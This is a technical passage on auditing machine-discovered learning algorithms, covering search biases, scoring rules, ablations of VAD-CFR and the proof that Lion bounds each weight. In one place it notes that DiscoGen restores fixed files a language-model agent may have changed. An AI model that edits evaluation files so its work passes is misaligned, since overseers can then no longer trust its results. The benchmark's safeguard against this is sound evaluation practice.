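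Shrinking steps suit a short training run because large early steps make fast progress and small late ones let the weights settle. Nobody knows why evolution selected the third mechanism, as Real and colleagues acknowledge. The number of classes may not be the cause, since the ten-class tasks also had more training examples. According to the supplement, they had 45,000 each, while the two-class tasks had 8,000.

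Properties that all the search tasks share can be harder to notice, because no control varies them. The random matrix mixes every pixel with every other, so the programs could gain nothing by treating neighbouring pixels differently from distant ones. The number of features caused a more obvious problem. Some evolved programs set the step size to the length of a vector, which happened to be a good value on the small search tasks. If the vector holds standardised features, its length is roughly the square root of their number, or 4 for 16 features and 55 for 3,072. Real and colleagues found that accuracy could fall dramatically on larger inputs and recovered when they replaced the formula with a tunable constant.

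The kinds of task matter as well. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), a neural network trained to serve as an update rule for reinforcement learning. Some of the same researchers later produced DiscoRL. LPG's inputs include the reward, the probability of the chosen action and a list of 30 numbers that the agent predicts. The developers gave these numbers no meaning, so the search determined how they were used. LPG never receives the agent's observations, so it can work in environments that look entirely different.

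The search used 15 toy environments. Ten were small grids where the agent collects objects, and five were "delayed chains", in which the first action determines a reward that arrives 5 to 50 steps later. The researchers then tested LPG on 57 Atari games, and it exceeded human performance on 14. LPG beat A2C, a hand-designed algorithm, in most of the toy environments but did worse than A2C on Atari overall.

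Oh and colleagues found that environments such as the delayed chains significantly improved the Atari results. A plausible reason is that a rule that credits only recent actions cannot solve a chain, and many games also reward actions long after the player takes them. But the Atari results also improved as the number of toy environments grew. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to vary the kind of environment while keeping the number fixed.

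### The score

The scoring formula can favour learners that nobody intended it to favour. AutoML-Zero takes the median over tasks. Suppose one program gets 90% on three tasks and 50% on two, while another gets 80% on all five. The first has the higher median, even though its mean is lower and it does no better than guessing on two tasks. The evaluation code also stops any program that takes more than four times as long as a plain neural network, so a learner slower than that cannot win, however accurate it is.

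Sygkounas and colleagues base their score for an update rule on the best result an agent reaches at any point during training. If one rule takes the agent to 450 points and keeps it there, while another briefly reaches 480 and then collapses to 50, the second rule gets the higher score. This suits a user who saves the best version of the agent during training, but a user who keeps the final version would prefer the first rule. The published score averages these peaks over five training runs in each of five environments, which reduces the effect of luck but still doesn't penalise a collapse.

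Scores may also reward things other than performance. In OPTScientist, a language model acting as reviewer turns the measurements into a score that rewards novelty and penalises memory use. The optimiser RS-MR keeps little information between updates, and an auditor should consider whether this helps training or mainly raised the optimiser's score.

### Training length

Searches usually train each candidate briefly because they have to train so many. AutoML-Zero's short runs went through 800 examples ten times, one example at a time, which makes 8,000 learning steps. All 30 searches produced step sizes that shrink during training. If a program shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule, it may almost stop learning long before the end of a longer run. An auditor would list "training lasts about 8,000 steps" as a candidate assumption.

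The configuration file normally gives the length of the scoring runs. The auditor can then look in the winning algorithm's code for constants of a similar size, such as the 500-iteration delay in VAD-CFR, a game-solving algorithm that AlphaEvolve produced.

An outer loop may also evaluate only a small part of each run. LPG's outer loop adjusted the rule according to the agent's performance after every five parameter updates, because a longer window would have needed too much memory. Even the shortest agent lifetimes lasted about 800 updates. This may favour changes that improve performance quickly over ones that help much later.

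Li and colleagues report direct evidence that training length can affect which learner is chosen. Their system ranked optimisers in short trial runs, then tested selected ones in longer training. The optimiser that did best in the short trials was not the final winner.

### The choice of the winner

Developers sometimes publish a program other than the one with the highest search score. In AutoML-Zero, each of 20 search experiments produced one candidate, and 13 of the candidates beat a hand-designed network on pairs of classes that the search had not used. The researchers chose the candidate that did best on these pairs, tuned its three constants on full-size images, and only then used the test images. They gave the hand-designed methods the same computing budget, so the comparison is fair, but the 84.1% accuracy belongs to the best of 20 programs after tuning. An auditor who wants to know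 what this kind of search typically produces should also ask for the other 19 programs.

Oh and colleagues describe LPG as discovered solely in toy environments, and the outer loop did train the rule only there. According to an appendix, however, they selected the rule and its settings by performance on two Atari games, Breakout and Boxing, and then reported results on all 57 games. Those two games are therefore not strictly held-out tasks, and selecting on them may also have favoured a rule that suits Atari games in general. The researchers also added a term to the update that slightly improved the Atari results, so the rule they tested was not exactly the one the search had produced.

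### Concealed tasks in DiscoGen

DiscoGen generates problems for language-model agents that write learning algorithms. Goldie, Wang and colleagues built it partly because existing benchmarks usually test an algorithm on the same data sets the agent used to develop it (*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, 2026).

A DiscoGen problem specifies which parts of a learner the agent may rewrite, such as the optimiser or the loss function, and which data sets serve as search tasks and which as held-out tasks. The editable parts start either empty or as standard code. The agent can run as many experiments on the search tasks as its budget allows. DiscoGen creates the code for the held-out tasks only after the agent has finished, and it restores any fixed files that the agent has changed. An auditor therefore has a clear record of what the agent could edit and which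 data it could use.

About 98% of the roughly 99 billion problems the system can generate come from one field, multi-agent reinforcement learning, because it has the most data sets to combine. The problems are therefore less varied than their number suggests. Goldie and colleagues recommend sampling the fields evenly.

They also selected a fixed set of problems, DiscoBench, and compared three language models with the standard code. They report Elo ratings, which are based on which one wins each head-to-head comparison. The 95% intervals are roughly 20 points either way.

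| Source of the algorithms | Rating on search tasks | Rating on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard code | 1129 | 1144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1031 | 998 |
| Devstral 2 | 948 | 928 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 892 | 931 |

The standard code's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 grew from 98 points on the search tasks to 146 on the held-out tasks. On the usual Elo scale, this raises its expected share of wins from about 64% to 70%. Its lead over Devstral 2 also grew, but its lead over GPT-OSS shrank. Goldie and colleagues see signs of overfitting to the search tasks, which seems fair for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Devstral 2. The ratings are relative, so they don't measure how much accuracy any algorithm lost.

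An auditor could find some of the overfitting just by reading the code. Many programs failed on the held-out tasks because the agent had hard-coded the dimensions of the search data.

A second experiment shows that people who choose a winner from search-task results alone can pick the wrong one. Another language model rewrote the agent's instructions 30 times, using results from 1, 5, 10 or 30 different problems. The researchers then compared the four sets of instructions on DiscoBench. In the fields that the rewriting had covered, the five-problem instructions had the highest rating on search tasks, at 1063, with the thirty-problem version close behind at 1047. On held-out tasks, the thirty-problem version led by 1067 to 978, a gap much larger than the uncertainty.

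Concealment protects held-out tasks only until someone uses their results to make a choice, because they then become part of the search.

### What the record leaves open

The pressures in a search are not enough to establish which biases the winner has. When AutoML-Zero's tasks had only 80 examples, there was a pressure towards added noise, but 22 of the 30 searches ended without it. In the control searches, long training runs meant there was no pressure towards shrinking steps, but three of them still produced such steps.

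Leaving a mechanism out of the search space does not prove that the resulting algorithm lacks it, either. LPG's search space did not include a value function, the estimate of future reward that most reinforcement-learning algorithms use. Yet the 30 numbers that LPG trained agents to predict contained enough information to recover the value function almost as accurately as a standard method computes it.

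Language models add assumptions that no search log contains. Sygkounas and colleagues ran the same search with GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, using the same restrictions, environments and score. The best rules from GPT-5.2 reached 0.65 to 0.69 on a scale where 1 is the top reference score, and those from Claude reached 0.37 to 0.47. With only two runs per model, the size of the gap is uncertain, but differences in the models' tendencies or knowledge evidently affected the search.

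An auditor can record a model's name, version and prompts, but usually cannot inspect its training data. This also makes concealing tasks less effective. DiscoGen hides the identity of the held-out data sets, but many are public, and a model's training data may describe methods that work well on them. Running the search again with a different language model can reveal some of the assumptions that come from training data, although two models trained on the same papers may share them.

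### A checklist for search records

For each row, the auditor should write down at least one assumption that a later test could refute.

| Part of the search | What to establish | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | Which operations and inputs candidates could use, and which parts people supplied | Language definition, settings for each experiment, prompts |
| Starting program | Where it came from, and which of its lines remain in the winner | Earliest entries in the candidate log |
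| Search tasks | Their number, kinds and sizes, and any property they all share | Task-generation code, appendices |
| Score | How it combines tasks, whether it uses peak or final results, and what it penalises | Evaluation code |
| Training length | How many updates each run contained, and whether the winner has constants of similar size | Configuration files, winner's code |
| Choice of the winner | How many candidates competed, which tasks decided, and what people changed afterwards | Selection scripts, appendices |
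| Language model, if any | Its version and instructions, and whether another model gives similar results | Prompt logs, repeated searches |

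## Removing parts of the algorithm and testing on new tasks

An auditor can use the record of a search to decide which mechanisms to suspect, but a mechanism in the winning program may contribute nothing. When the learner is readable code, the auditor can check by ablation, which means removing one component and measuring what changes. Running each ablation on both the search tasks and held-out tasks helps separate broadly useful components from those that suit only the search tasks.

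### The ablation procedure

The auditor starts by dividing the program into components, each a line or group of lines with one identifiable effect, such as a step-size schedule. For each component, the auditor makes a copy of the program without it and runs the copy on all the search tasks and all the held-out tasks. This gives two numbers:

- Search loss: the full program's score on the search tasks minus the copy's score on them.
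- Held-out loss: the same difference on the held-out tasks.

A positive loss means that the component was helping, and a negative loss means that the program does better without it.

The auditor can rarely just delete a component, because later lines use its output. Instead, the auditor has to replace it with something neutral, such as 1 for a multiplier, 0 for an added term or a constant for a schedule. The choice of constant can change the result. For example, if a schedule reduces the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 during training, a copy with a constant step of 0.1 may fail only because that step is too large, while a copy with a constant of 0.03 might do as well as the original. Trying several constants and keeping the one that does best on the search tasks makes the comparison fairer. A similar problem arises because the search chose the program's other constants with the component present.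 If computing power allows, the auditor can retune them for each copy, again using only the search tasks.

### Reading the two losses

| Search tasks | Held-out tasks | Likely explanation | Alternative to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Loss | The component helps on both sets of tasks | It depends on a property that both sets share and other tasks may lack |
| Loss | No loss | The component suits something particular to the search tasks | The held-out score hides a loss on some tasks |
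| No loss | Loss | The component helps in conditions that the search tasks lacked | The held-out difference is due to chance |
| No loss | No loss | The component does nothing | Another component does the same job |

If removing a component hurts performance on the held-out tasks but not on the search tasks, it is puzzling that the component survived the search, because it didn't improve the search score. It may have come from the starting program, or a language model may have added it because published algorithms use something similar.

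If removing a component makes no difference on any task tested, the auditor should check whether that component ever takes effect. VAD-CFR, the algorithm examined below, limits one of its exponents to a maximum of 4, but the formula for that exponent never gives more than 3.5. The limit therefore has no effect on any task, and the auditor can establish this from the formula without running an experiment.

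### Regret minimisation and exploitability

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz et al., 2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve CFR+, a hand-designed algorithm for games with hidden information, such as poker. The team, which is from Google DeepMind and separate from the one behind OPTScientist, ran ablations on both the games used in the search and the test games.

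CFR+ belongs to a family of algorithms that minimise regret. The regret for an action is how much better it would have done than the action the player took. If a player chooses rock and the opponent chooses paper, the player loses 1 point. Scissors would have won 1, so its regret is 2, and paper would have drawn, so its regret is 1. Regret matching adds up these values over many rounds and plays each action in proportion to its total, ignoring negative totals. After this round, it would play scissors two-thirds of the time and paper one-third.

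Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) keeps separate totals for every situation a player can distinguish, such as holding a king after the opponent has bet. The policy can keep changing between iterations, so CFR returns an average of its policies. In two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, this average approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

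Exploitability measures how far the players' policies are from a Nash equilibrium, where it is zero. It is the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best possible reply while everyone else's policy stays fixed. Suppose one player in rock-paper-scissors always chooses rock and the other chooses at random. The first player can't gain by switching, but the second can gain 1 point per round by always choosing paper, so the exploitability is 0.5.

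### The games and the score

The four search games were three-player Kuhn poker and two-player Leduc poker (both tiny versions of poker), Goofspiel with four cards, in which players bid cards for prizes, and Liar's Dice with five-sided dice. The 14 test games include larger versions of these, Blotto, in which players divide troops between battlefields, and two sizes of Battleship. All the games are small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, so differences between versions of an algorithm are not due to sampling noise.

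Exploitability can vary by many powers of ten, so Li and colleagues compare algorithms by log-improvement. One extra point on this scale means exploitability is ten times lower. They summarise the scores on each set of games by the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters and averages the rest. This average covers just two scores for the search games and seven or eight for the test games.

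The interquartile mean keeps one extreme score from dominating the result, but it can also hide a serious failure. If the scores on four games are 2, 3, 4 and 5, the interquartile mean is 3.5, and it stays at 3.5 if the lowest score falls to −3. An auditor should therefore also look at the results for each game.

The search chose its winner by a different measure, the plain average of exploitability over the four search games. Lowering one game's exploitability from 0.001 to 0.0000001 adds four points of log-improvement to that game but barely changes the plain average. A large loss in the ablation therefore does not show that the search strongly favoured the component.

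### Ablating VAD-CFR

The search produced VAD-CFR, short for volatility-adaptive discounted CFR. Its code changes how CFR+ accumulates regret, chooses a policy and averages policies:

- To accumulate regret, it multiplies positive new regrets by 1.1 and shrinks the old totals before adding the new values. The shrinkage depends on volatility, a running average of the size of recent regrets. At the 100th iteration, the program keeps 99.9% of a positive total when volatility is zero and 99.0% when it is at its maximum. For negative totals, it keeps 39% and 6%.
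- To choose a policy, it forecasts the next regret totals and raises the positive ones to the power 1.5. Totals of 3 and 1 then give the leading action a probability of 84%, where regret matching would give 75%.
- To average policies, it ignores everything before iteration 500, a delay that Li and colleagues call a warm start. It then gives later iterations more weight.

WOP-CFR is a reduced version of the algorithm. The bracketed factors in the table convert each difference into an approximate change in exploitability.

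| Change to VAD-CFR | Search games | Test games |
|---|---|---|
| Remove volatility tracking | Loses 0.842 (7 times higher) | Loses 0.029 (7% higher) |
| Remove the warm start | Loses 5.256 (180,000 times higher) | Loses 2.003 (100 times higher) |
| Reduce to WOP-CFR | Loses 0.802 (6 times higher) | Gains 0.119 (1.3 times lower) |

Volatility tracking helps on the search games but has almost no effect on the test games. A possible reason is that the code measures volatility by dividing the size of the regrets by 2, the assumed maximum. Counterfactual regrets are weighted by the probability that chance and the other players lead to the situation, so they tend to be tiny in large games. Measured volatility would then stay near zero, and removing the tracking would change little. An auditor could test this explanation by multiplying every payoff in a game by 100. The best strategies and the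 behavior of plain regret matching would stay the same, but VAD-CFR would measure far higher volatility.

"Volatility" may also be a misleading name. The code keeps a running average in which each new value counts for 10%. If a single average serves the whole game, as the code's interface suggests, it mostly reflects the last twenty or so situations the program visited. The largest game has 347,810 situations, so the average would be a poor measure of how much the whole policy is changing.

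The ablations also weaken the original account of why VAD-CFR works. In February 2026, Li and colleagues reported that VAD-CFR outperformed the best existing algorithms, and they listed volatility-sensitive discounting among the mechanisms responsible. Their revised paper describes VAD-CFR as consistently competitive, and in its ablations volatility tracking contributes almost nothing to the results on test games.

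### The warm start and the length of a run

The warm start matters far more than volatility tracking on both sets of games. The search scored every candidate after exactly 1,000 iterations, and the test runs had the same length, so a delay of 500 iterations may work well partly because it is half of 1,000. The results therefore don't establish that early policies are poor and that any run benefits from leaving them out.

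Li and colleagues point out that the language model's prompt did not mention the 1,000-iteration limit. The model therefore could not have calculated the delay from the limit, but the scores could still have favoured that delay. If the model proposed delays of 50, 500 and 900 in different programs, the search would keep whichever did best at iteration 1,000. The number 500 also appears in AOD-CFR, an algorithm from an earlier trial with slightly different search games, where three schedules end after 500 iterations. That could reflect the same selection by score, or a language model's tendency to choose round numbers.

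The effect of a fixed delay changes with the length of the run. When volatility is near zero, VAD-CFR weights each policy roughly by the square of its iteration number, which gives the following shares:

| Length of run | Iterations the warm start ignores | Share of the averaging weight they would have had |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | All | 100% |
| 600 | 83% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 2,000 | 25% | 1.6% |
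| 10,000 | 5% | 0.01% |

After 400 iterations, there is no average policy to return. In a run of 10,000 iterations, the warm start removes very little weight, although even 0.01% of the weight could matter if the later policies are almost perfect. The warm start might also end too early in a game where policies are still poor after several thousand iterations.

Li and colleagues report only one scoring length, 1,000 iterations, and one delay, 500, so the concern about run length is an inference from the code and the search settings that no experiment has confirmed. An auditor could test this by running VAD-CFR for 600, 1,000, 2,000 and 10,000 iterations, each time with no delay, a delay of 500 and a delay of half the run. If a delay of half the run is consistently best, the general rule is to discard the first half, and 500 was just its value for this search. If 500 is best at every length,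 the delay probably reflects how long these games take to settle.

### Evolved solvers for PSRO

The same paper applies AlphaEvolve to PSRO (policy-space response oracles), which solves a game by building up a collection of policies. In each round, PSRO chooses a mixture of its policies and adds a best response to that mixture. AlphaEvolve changed how PSRO chooses the mixture. The resulting algorithm, SHOR-PSRO, blends regret matching with a preference for the policies with the highest current payoffs. This preference weakens over the first 75 rounds, and the search scored candidates at round 100, so SHOR-PSRO may also depend on the length of the run.

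Li and colleagues provide some evidence from other run lengths. They tested SHOR-PSRO and a related solver, PM-PSRO, on thousands of random games with three to five players and 20 to 100 actions per player. Each run had as many rounds as a player had actions. Both solvers reached lower exploitability than the standard ones in every configuration. In a 20-round run, SHOR-PSRO's weight on high-earning policies falls only from 0.30 to 0.23, whereas the full schedule ends at 0.05. SHOR-PSRO can evidently do well without completing its schedule, though none of these runs was longer than the search's own. Because the payoffs are random, the results can't come from features of poker or Goofspiel.

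### Components that interact

Removing components one at a time can give misleading results when they affect one another. If components A and B each prevent the same failure, performance may fall greatly when both are removed, even though it doesn't fall when only one is. The auditor can measure this interaction by adding the drops in performance from removing each component alone, then subtracting that sum from the drop when both are removed. A result far from zero means that the components interact.

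VAD-CFR's averaging code gives more weight to policies from iterations with large regrets in two ways. The first is a factor described in a code comment, which multiplies a policy's weight by about 1.2 if the largest regret is 1. The second is an exponent on the iteration number that rises with regret. At iteration 1,000, the same regret raises the exponent enough to multiply the weight by about 180. An auditor who removed only the first factor would probably see little change, and might wrongly conclude that favouring high-regret iterations doesn't matter.

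In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, a later paper by the same team, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) removed the components of an evolved tree-search algorithm in turn. Such algorithms choose a move by simulating possible continuations. When a neural network evaluated the positions, every removal made the results worse. When human-readable code evaluated them, some removals helped and others hurt. The researchers suggest that the components act jointly.

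If an auditor divides VAD-CFR into nine components, there are nine single removals, 36 pairs and 512 combinations in total. Testing every pair is realistic for small games. For a learner that takes days to train, the auditor could test only pairs that change the same quantity, such as the weights in an average.

In an ablation, the choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of components. In the tree-search paper, the search rewarded good results against particular opponents. One evolved module guessed the hidden cards from the opponents' moves, and adding it to an otherwise evolved program raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to deception, since an opponent can choose moves that make the guesses wrong. An ablation that measured only results against the original opponents could easily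 have missed this weakness.

### What the test games can support

Results on the test games helped decide which components to remove from VAD-CFR, so these games were not held-out tasks for WOP-CFR. WOP-CFR's gain of 0.119 on them may reflect the removal of components fitted to the search games, but some of it may come from choosing the reduction that happened to suit the test games. Fourteen games are also few for measuring so small a difference. A fair test would freeze WOP-CFR and compare it with VAD-CFR on games not yet used for either algorithm.

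Li and colleagues acknowledge that three families of games (poker, Goofspiel and Liar's Dice) appear in both the search and test sets. Testing on a game such as Liar's Dice with six-sided dice shows whether an algorithm can handle a larger version of a game used in the search, but it is much weaker evidence of how the algorithm would do on an unfamiliar game. Blotto and the two sizes of Battleship are better tests of that. However, the interquartile mean drops about three scores at each end, so it could leave out all three of these games if they were the ones on which VAD-CFR did worst.

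They also acknowledge that VAD-CFR came from a single search run. Its ablations can show which components this program relies on, but not whether another run would have found a warm start. In the tree-search paper, Li and colleagues ran five independent searches, which produced quite different formulas for exploring moves and updating their estimated values. On average, the five winners ranked above PUCT, a standard hand-designed method, in 62% of 19 held-out games and 70% of 360 computer-generated ones. Because the winners performed well with different components, a component's importance in one of them is weak evidence that the problem requires it.

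## Deriving the bias of an update rule from its formula

When an update rule is short enough to write as a formula, an auditor can sometimes prove how it behaves on every task that meets certain conditions, whereas an ablation only measures what a component does on the tasks tested. The proof may reveal a bias that nobody intended. The best-studied case is Lion, an optimiser that a program search produced in early 2023 and a separate team analysed later that year.

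### The program search behind Lion

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for short programs that train neural networks. At each training step, a program receives the model's weights, the gradient and the current step size, and returns the change to the weights. It can store two variables from one step to the next and combine its inputs with 45 mathematical functions. The search used the same kind of evolution as AutoML-Zero.

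Every program in the initial population was a copy of AdamW, which keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. AdamW also applies decoupled weight decay, which subtracts a small fraction of each weight at every step, separately from the gradient term. Starting from AdamW probably mattered a great deal. When the researchers tried more than two million random programs, the best was still far worse than AdamW.

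The search scored candidate programs on small transformers that trained in under 20 minutes, although some of the intended uses were over 10,000 times larger. Promising programs then had to beat the baseline on tasks ten times the size, and then a hundred times the size. These tests were necessary because half of 50 searches began to overfit early, with the search score still rising while results on larger tasks got worse.

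### From the evolved program to the published formula

By the end of a search, about 70% of a typical program's statements had no effect on its output, and software removed them automatically. People then simplified the rest of the winning program by hand. They deleted a clipping operation and an arcsine because the results were no worse without them, and noticed that three lines divided a running average by its own absolute value, which leaves only the sign. Those lines had evolved from AdamW's division by the typical size of the gradient.

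The simplified optimiser, Lion, does three things to each weight at every step:

1. c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
2. new w = w − η(sign(c) + λw)
3. new m = β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

| Symbol | Meaning | Default value |
|---|---|---|
| w | The weight | |
| g | The gradient of the loss for this weight | |
| m | A running average of past gradients (the momentum) | Starts at 0 |
| c | A blend of the momentum and the current gradient | |
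| sign(c) | +1 if c is positive, −1 if it is negative, 0 if it is zero | |
| β₁ | The share of the momentum in the blend | 0.9 |
| β₂ | The share of the old momentum that survives each step | 0.99 |
| η | The step size | Set by the user |
| λ | The strength of weight decay | Set by the user |

Apart from decay, every weight moves by the same distance η, whether its gradient is 0.001 or 100.

Lion is a slightly modified version of the program that evolution produced. The evolved program updated its running average in two stages, with constants of about 0.9 and 1.109. Lion's β₂ of 0.99 is the product of the rounded values 0.9 and 1.1, but the product of the unrounded constants is 0.998. The evolved program therefore averaged gradients over roughly 560 steps, while Lion averages them over about 100. An auditor has to decide which program a claim is about, because the large-scale results were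 obtained with Lion.

### The limit on each weight

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization* that Lion with weight decay λ minimises the loss subject to every weight lying within 1/λ of zero. Nobody designed this limit, which follows from combining the weight decay that human designers had put into AdamW with the sign operation produced by evolutionary search.

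The sign term can push a weight away from zero by at most η per step. Decay pulls it back by η × λ × |w|, which grows with the weight, and the two balance when |w| is 1/λ. With λ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, the limit is 10:

| Weight | Inward pull from decay | Net change if the sign term pushes outward | Net change if it pushes inward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.002 outward | 0.018 inward |
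| 10 | 0.010 | None | 0.020 inward |
| 12 | 0.012 | 0.002 inward | 0.022 inward |

A weight of 12 moves towards 10 even if the gradient pushes it outward at every step. Its excess over 10 shrinks by at least 0.1% per step, so it halves within about 700 steps. A weight that starts below 10 can get close to 10 but never pass it. This argument holds for any loss, any data and any momentum settings, provided that η × λ is less than 1. It also covers the evolved program before people simplified it, when a λ of 0.46 limited each weight to about 2.2.

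Experiments agree with the algebra. Chen, Liu and colleagues used Lion to train ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. With λ = 10, all the weights were within 0.1 of zero after about 200 steps, whereas with λ = 0 they kept growing.

Lion may have inherited part of this bias from its starting program, AdamW. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) cites earlier work that found AdamW also solves a constrained problem, if it converges. Lion's weights satisfy the limit whether or not training converges.

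### The Lyapunov argument

The balance of pushes proves that weights stay within the limit, but not that Lion finds a low loss there. Decay could still pull every weight away from its best value, as it does in ordinary gradient descent. For example, if the loss is (w − 1.5)² and weight decay is 0.5, gradient descent settles at 1.2 rather than 1.5.

With the same decay, Lion settles around the minimum at 1.5. Ignoring momentum, a weight just below 1.5 moves up by 0.25η, because the sign term adds η and decay subtracts 0.75η. A weight just above 1.5 moves down by 1.75η. Lion therefore takes seven small upward steps for each large downward one. If λ is 1.5 instead, the limit is 0.67, and Lion stops there with a loss of 0.69.

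To prove something similar for many weights with momentum, Chen, Liu and colleagues use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never rises as a system evolves. The total energy of a pendulum with friction is an example. The loss itself will not do, since momentum can carry a weight past the minimum and make the loss rise for a while. The proof first imagines infinitely small steps, so that the weights follow a smooth path, and then goes as follows:

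1. Outside the limit, decay is stronger than the sign term, so the distance to the permitted region shrinks exponentially. Once inside, the weights stay inside.
2. Inside the limit, define H as the loss plus a positive constant times the sum of |m| + λwm over all the weights. Since |λw| is at most 1, this extra term is never negative. For λ = 0.1 and m = −2, which pushes the weight up, it is 2 when w is 0, 0.4 when w is 8, and 0 when w is 10. It acts as a store of unused momentum.
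3. The rate of change of H is minus the sum of two quantities, plus some terms that cancel. Neither quantity can be negative, because the sign function never falls as its input rises. H therefore never rises.
4. If the loss has a lowest possible value, H cannot fall forever. It can level off only where each weight either has a gradient of zero or sits at its limit with the gradient pushing outward. These are the stationary points of the constrained problem.

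The researchers found H by starting from the inequalities in step 3 and working backwards "with some guesswork". They don't know whether a random search produced a rule with such a tidy theory by coincidence or because the design of the search space made this likely.

"Minimises" overstates the result, because a neural network's loss can have many stationary points and the theorem does not guarantee that Lion will reach the lowest one. The smooth-path version also assumes a smoother update than Lion's sign function. A separate theorem for finite steps covers the sign function, but it leaves an error proportional to the step size, much like the hovering around 1.5. This error does not affect the limit on the weights, and Chen, Liu and colleagues expect it to matter little in practice because step sizes are usually small or shrink during training.

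### Settings in which the limit matters

Lion's users choose λ, and they choose very different values. The settings below are the ones Chen, Liang and colleagues used.

| Model | Step size | λ | Limit on each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, an image transformer, with heavily altered training images | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Diffusion models, which generate images | 0.00003 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Language model with 7.5 billion parameters | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 |

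Over the language model's roughly 100,000 training steps, the sign term could have moved a weight by at most 10, even if it had pushed in the same direction every time. A weight that started near zero could not have come close to 100, so the limit had no effect on this run. The image transformer trained for nearly as many steps with a limit a thousand times smaller, which could easily have affected that run.

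When Chen, Liang and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet without heavily altering the images, Lion had a higher training loss than AdamW (0.75 against 0.61) but classified more validation images correctly (77.4% against 75.5%). They suggested that the sign operation adds noise, which helps the model generalise. But a tight limit on the weights could also raise the training loss and improve generalisation. An auditor could test this by lowering λ while keeping the sign operation. If Lion's advantage disappeared, noise from the sign operation could not be the whole explanation.

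### From weights to functions

Inductive bias concerns which function a learner chooses, and a limit on weights does not determine that. In the small linear model of the coloured blocks, any colour and shape weights that sum to 1 fit both training examples. With λ = 0.5, Lion's limit is 2, which permits using colour alone, shape alone or any mixture of the two. The theorem therefore does not determine the prediction for the blue sphere.

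The formula itself can settle it. The two weights always have equal gradients, so they receive the same sign. Only decay can change the difference between the two weights, and it shrinks that difference at every step. After a long run, the weights are equal:

| Start (colour, shape) | λ | How colour is coded | Final weights, approximately | Output for the blue sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0) | 0 | ±1 | (0.8, 0.2) | +0.6, stable |
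| (0.6, 0) | 0.5 | ±1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0, undecided |
| (0.6, 0) | 4 | ±1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0, undecided |
| (0.6, 0) | 0.5 | ±10 | (0.09, 0.09) | +0.8, stable |

When λ is 4, the limit is 0.25 and the model can no longer fit the training targets. It outputs 0.5 for the blue cube instead of 1. In the last row, colour is recorded as +10 or −10 instead of +1 or −1. The blocks are the same and Lion still makes the weights equal, but colour now contributes more to the output because its input is larger, so the model follows colour.

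This supports a conditional claim. When a linear model has two inputs that are always positive multiples of each other in the training data, Lion will give them almost equal weights if it trains for long enough with some weight decay, whatever the initial weights. The claim is about functions only because its conditions also specify the model and how the inputs are coded.

A limit on the weights constrains the function even less in larger networks. Suppose a network has one hidden layer, each unit passes on its weighted input, and every weight is at most 0.5. A path through one hidden unit can multiply its input by at most 0.25, but 100 such paths together can multiply it by 25. A wider network can therefore represent steeper functions under the same limit. Some networks also rescale each layer's output to a standard size, so shrinking all the weights in a layer may not change the function.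 For such models, an auditor needs experiments to find out which function the optimiser selects.

### Lion-K and Muon

The analysis covers a whole family of optimisers, which Chen, Liu and colleagues call Lion-K. Each member replaces the sign with the slope of some convex function K, meaning a bowl-shaped function that may have flat sides or sharp corners. For Lion, K is the sum of absolute values, whose slope is +1 or −1 for each weight. The choice of K determines which limits or penalties the optimiser imposes:

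| Update that replaces the sign | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|
| The whole vector of momenta, rescaled to length 1 | The vector of weights has length at most 1/λ |
| The sign, or 0 if the momentum is small | Lion's limit, plus a penalty that favours weights of exactly zero |
| The momentum itself, cut off at a maximum size and rescaled | Lion's limit, plus a penalty on squared weights |

In the second row, a line of code that ignores small momenta makes the optimiser favour sparse models. Someone auditing evolved code could mistake such a line for harmless tidying.

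No member of the family is best for every architecture. Chen, Liu and colleagues compared several and found that Lion's sign update did best on an image transformer and a small language model, but the order was reversed on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. They consider this consistent with Lion's origins, because the search that found it scored candidates only on transformers. In the original tests, too, Lion beat AdamW on ResNet-50 by only about 0.1 percentage points.

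In 2025, Chen, Li and Liu added Muon to the family. Muon is a recent hand-designed optimiser that treats a layer's weights as a matrix. A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values measure the stretching along its main directions. Muon replaces the momentum matrix with one that has the same main directions but singular values of 1. With weight decay λ, it limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix (the spectral norm) to 1/λ. As with Lion, each step multiplies any excess by at most 1 − ηλ if the step size η is below 1/λ.

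The two limits can differ greatly. With λ = 0.1, Lion permits a 2 × 2 matrix in which every entry is 10. That matrix can stretch an input by a factor of 20, which is twice Muon's limit. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, Lion permits stretching by a factor of up to 10,000. Muon's limit constrains the layer's function more directly, because it caps how much the layer can amplify a change in its input. It still doesn't determine which of the permitted functions the network will learn.

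Chen, Li and Liu also cover gradients calculated from random batches of data, as in most real training. In that case, their guarantee includes an error that grows with gradient noise and shrinks as batches get larger. The guarantee assumes that Muon computes its replacement matrix exactly, but practical versions use a short series of approximations. If the approximate matrix had a largest singular value of 1.2, the limit would rise to 1.2/λ.

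### An evolved loss for reinforcement learning

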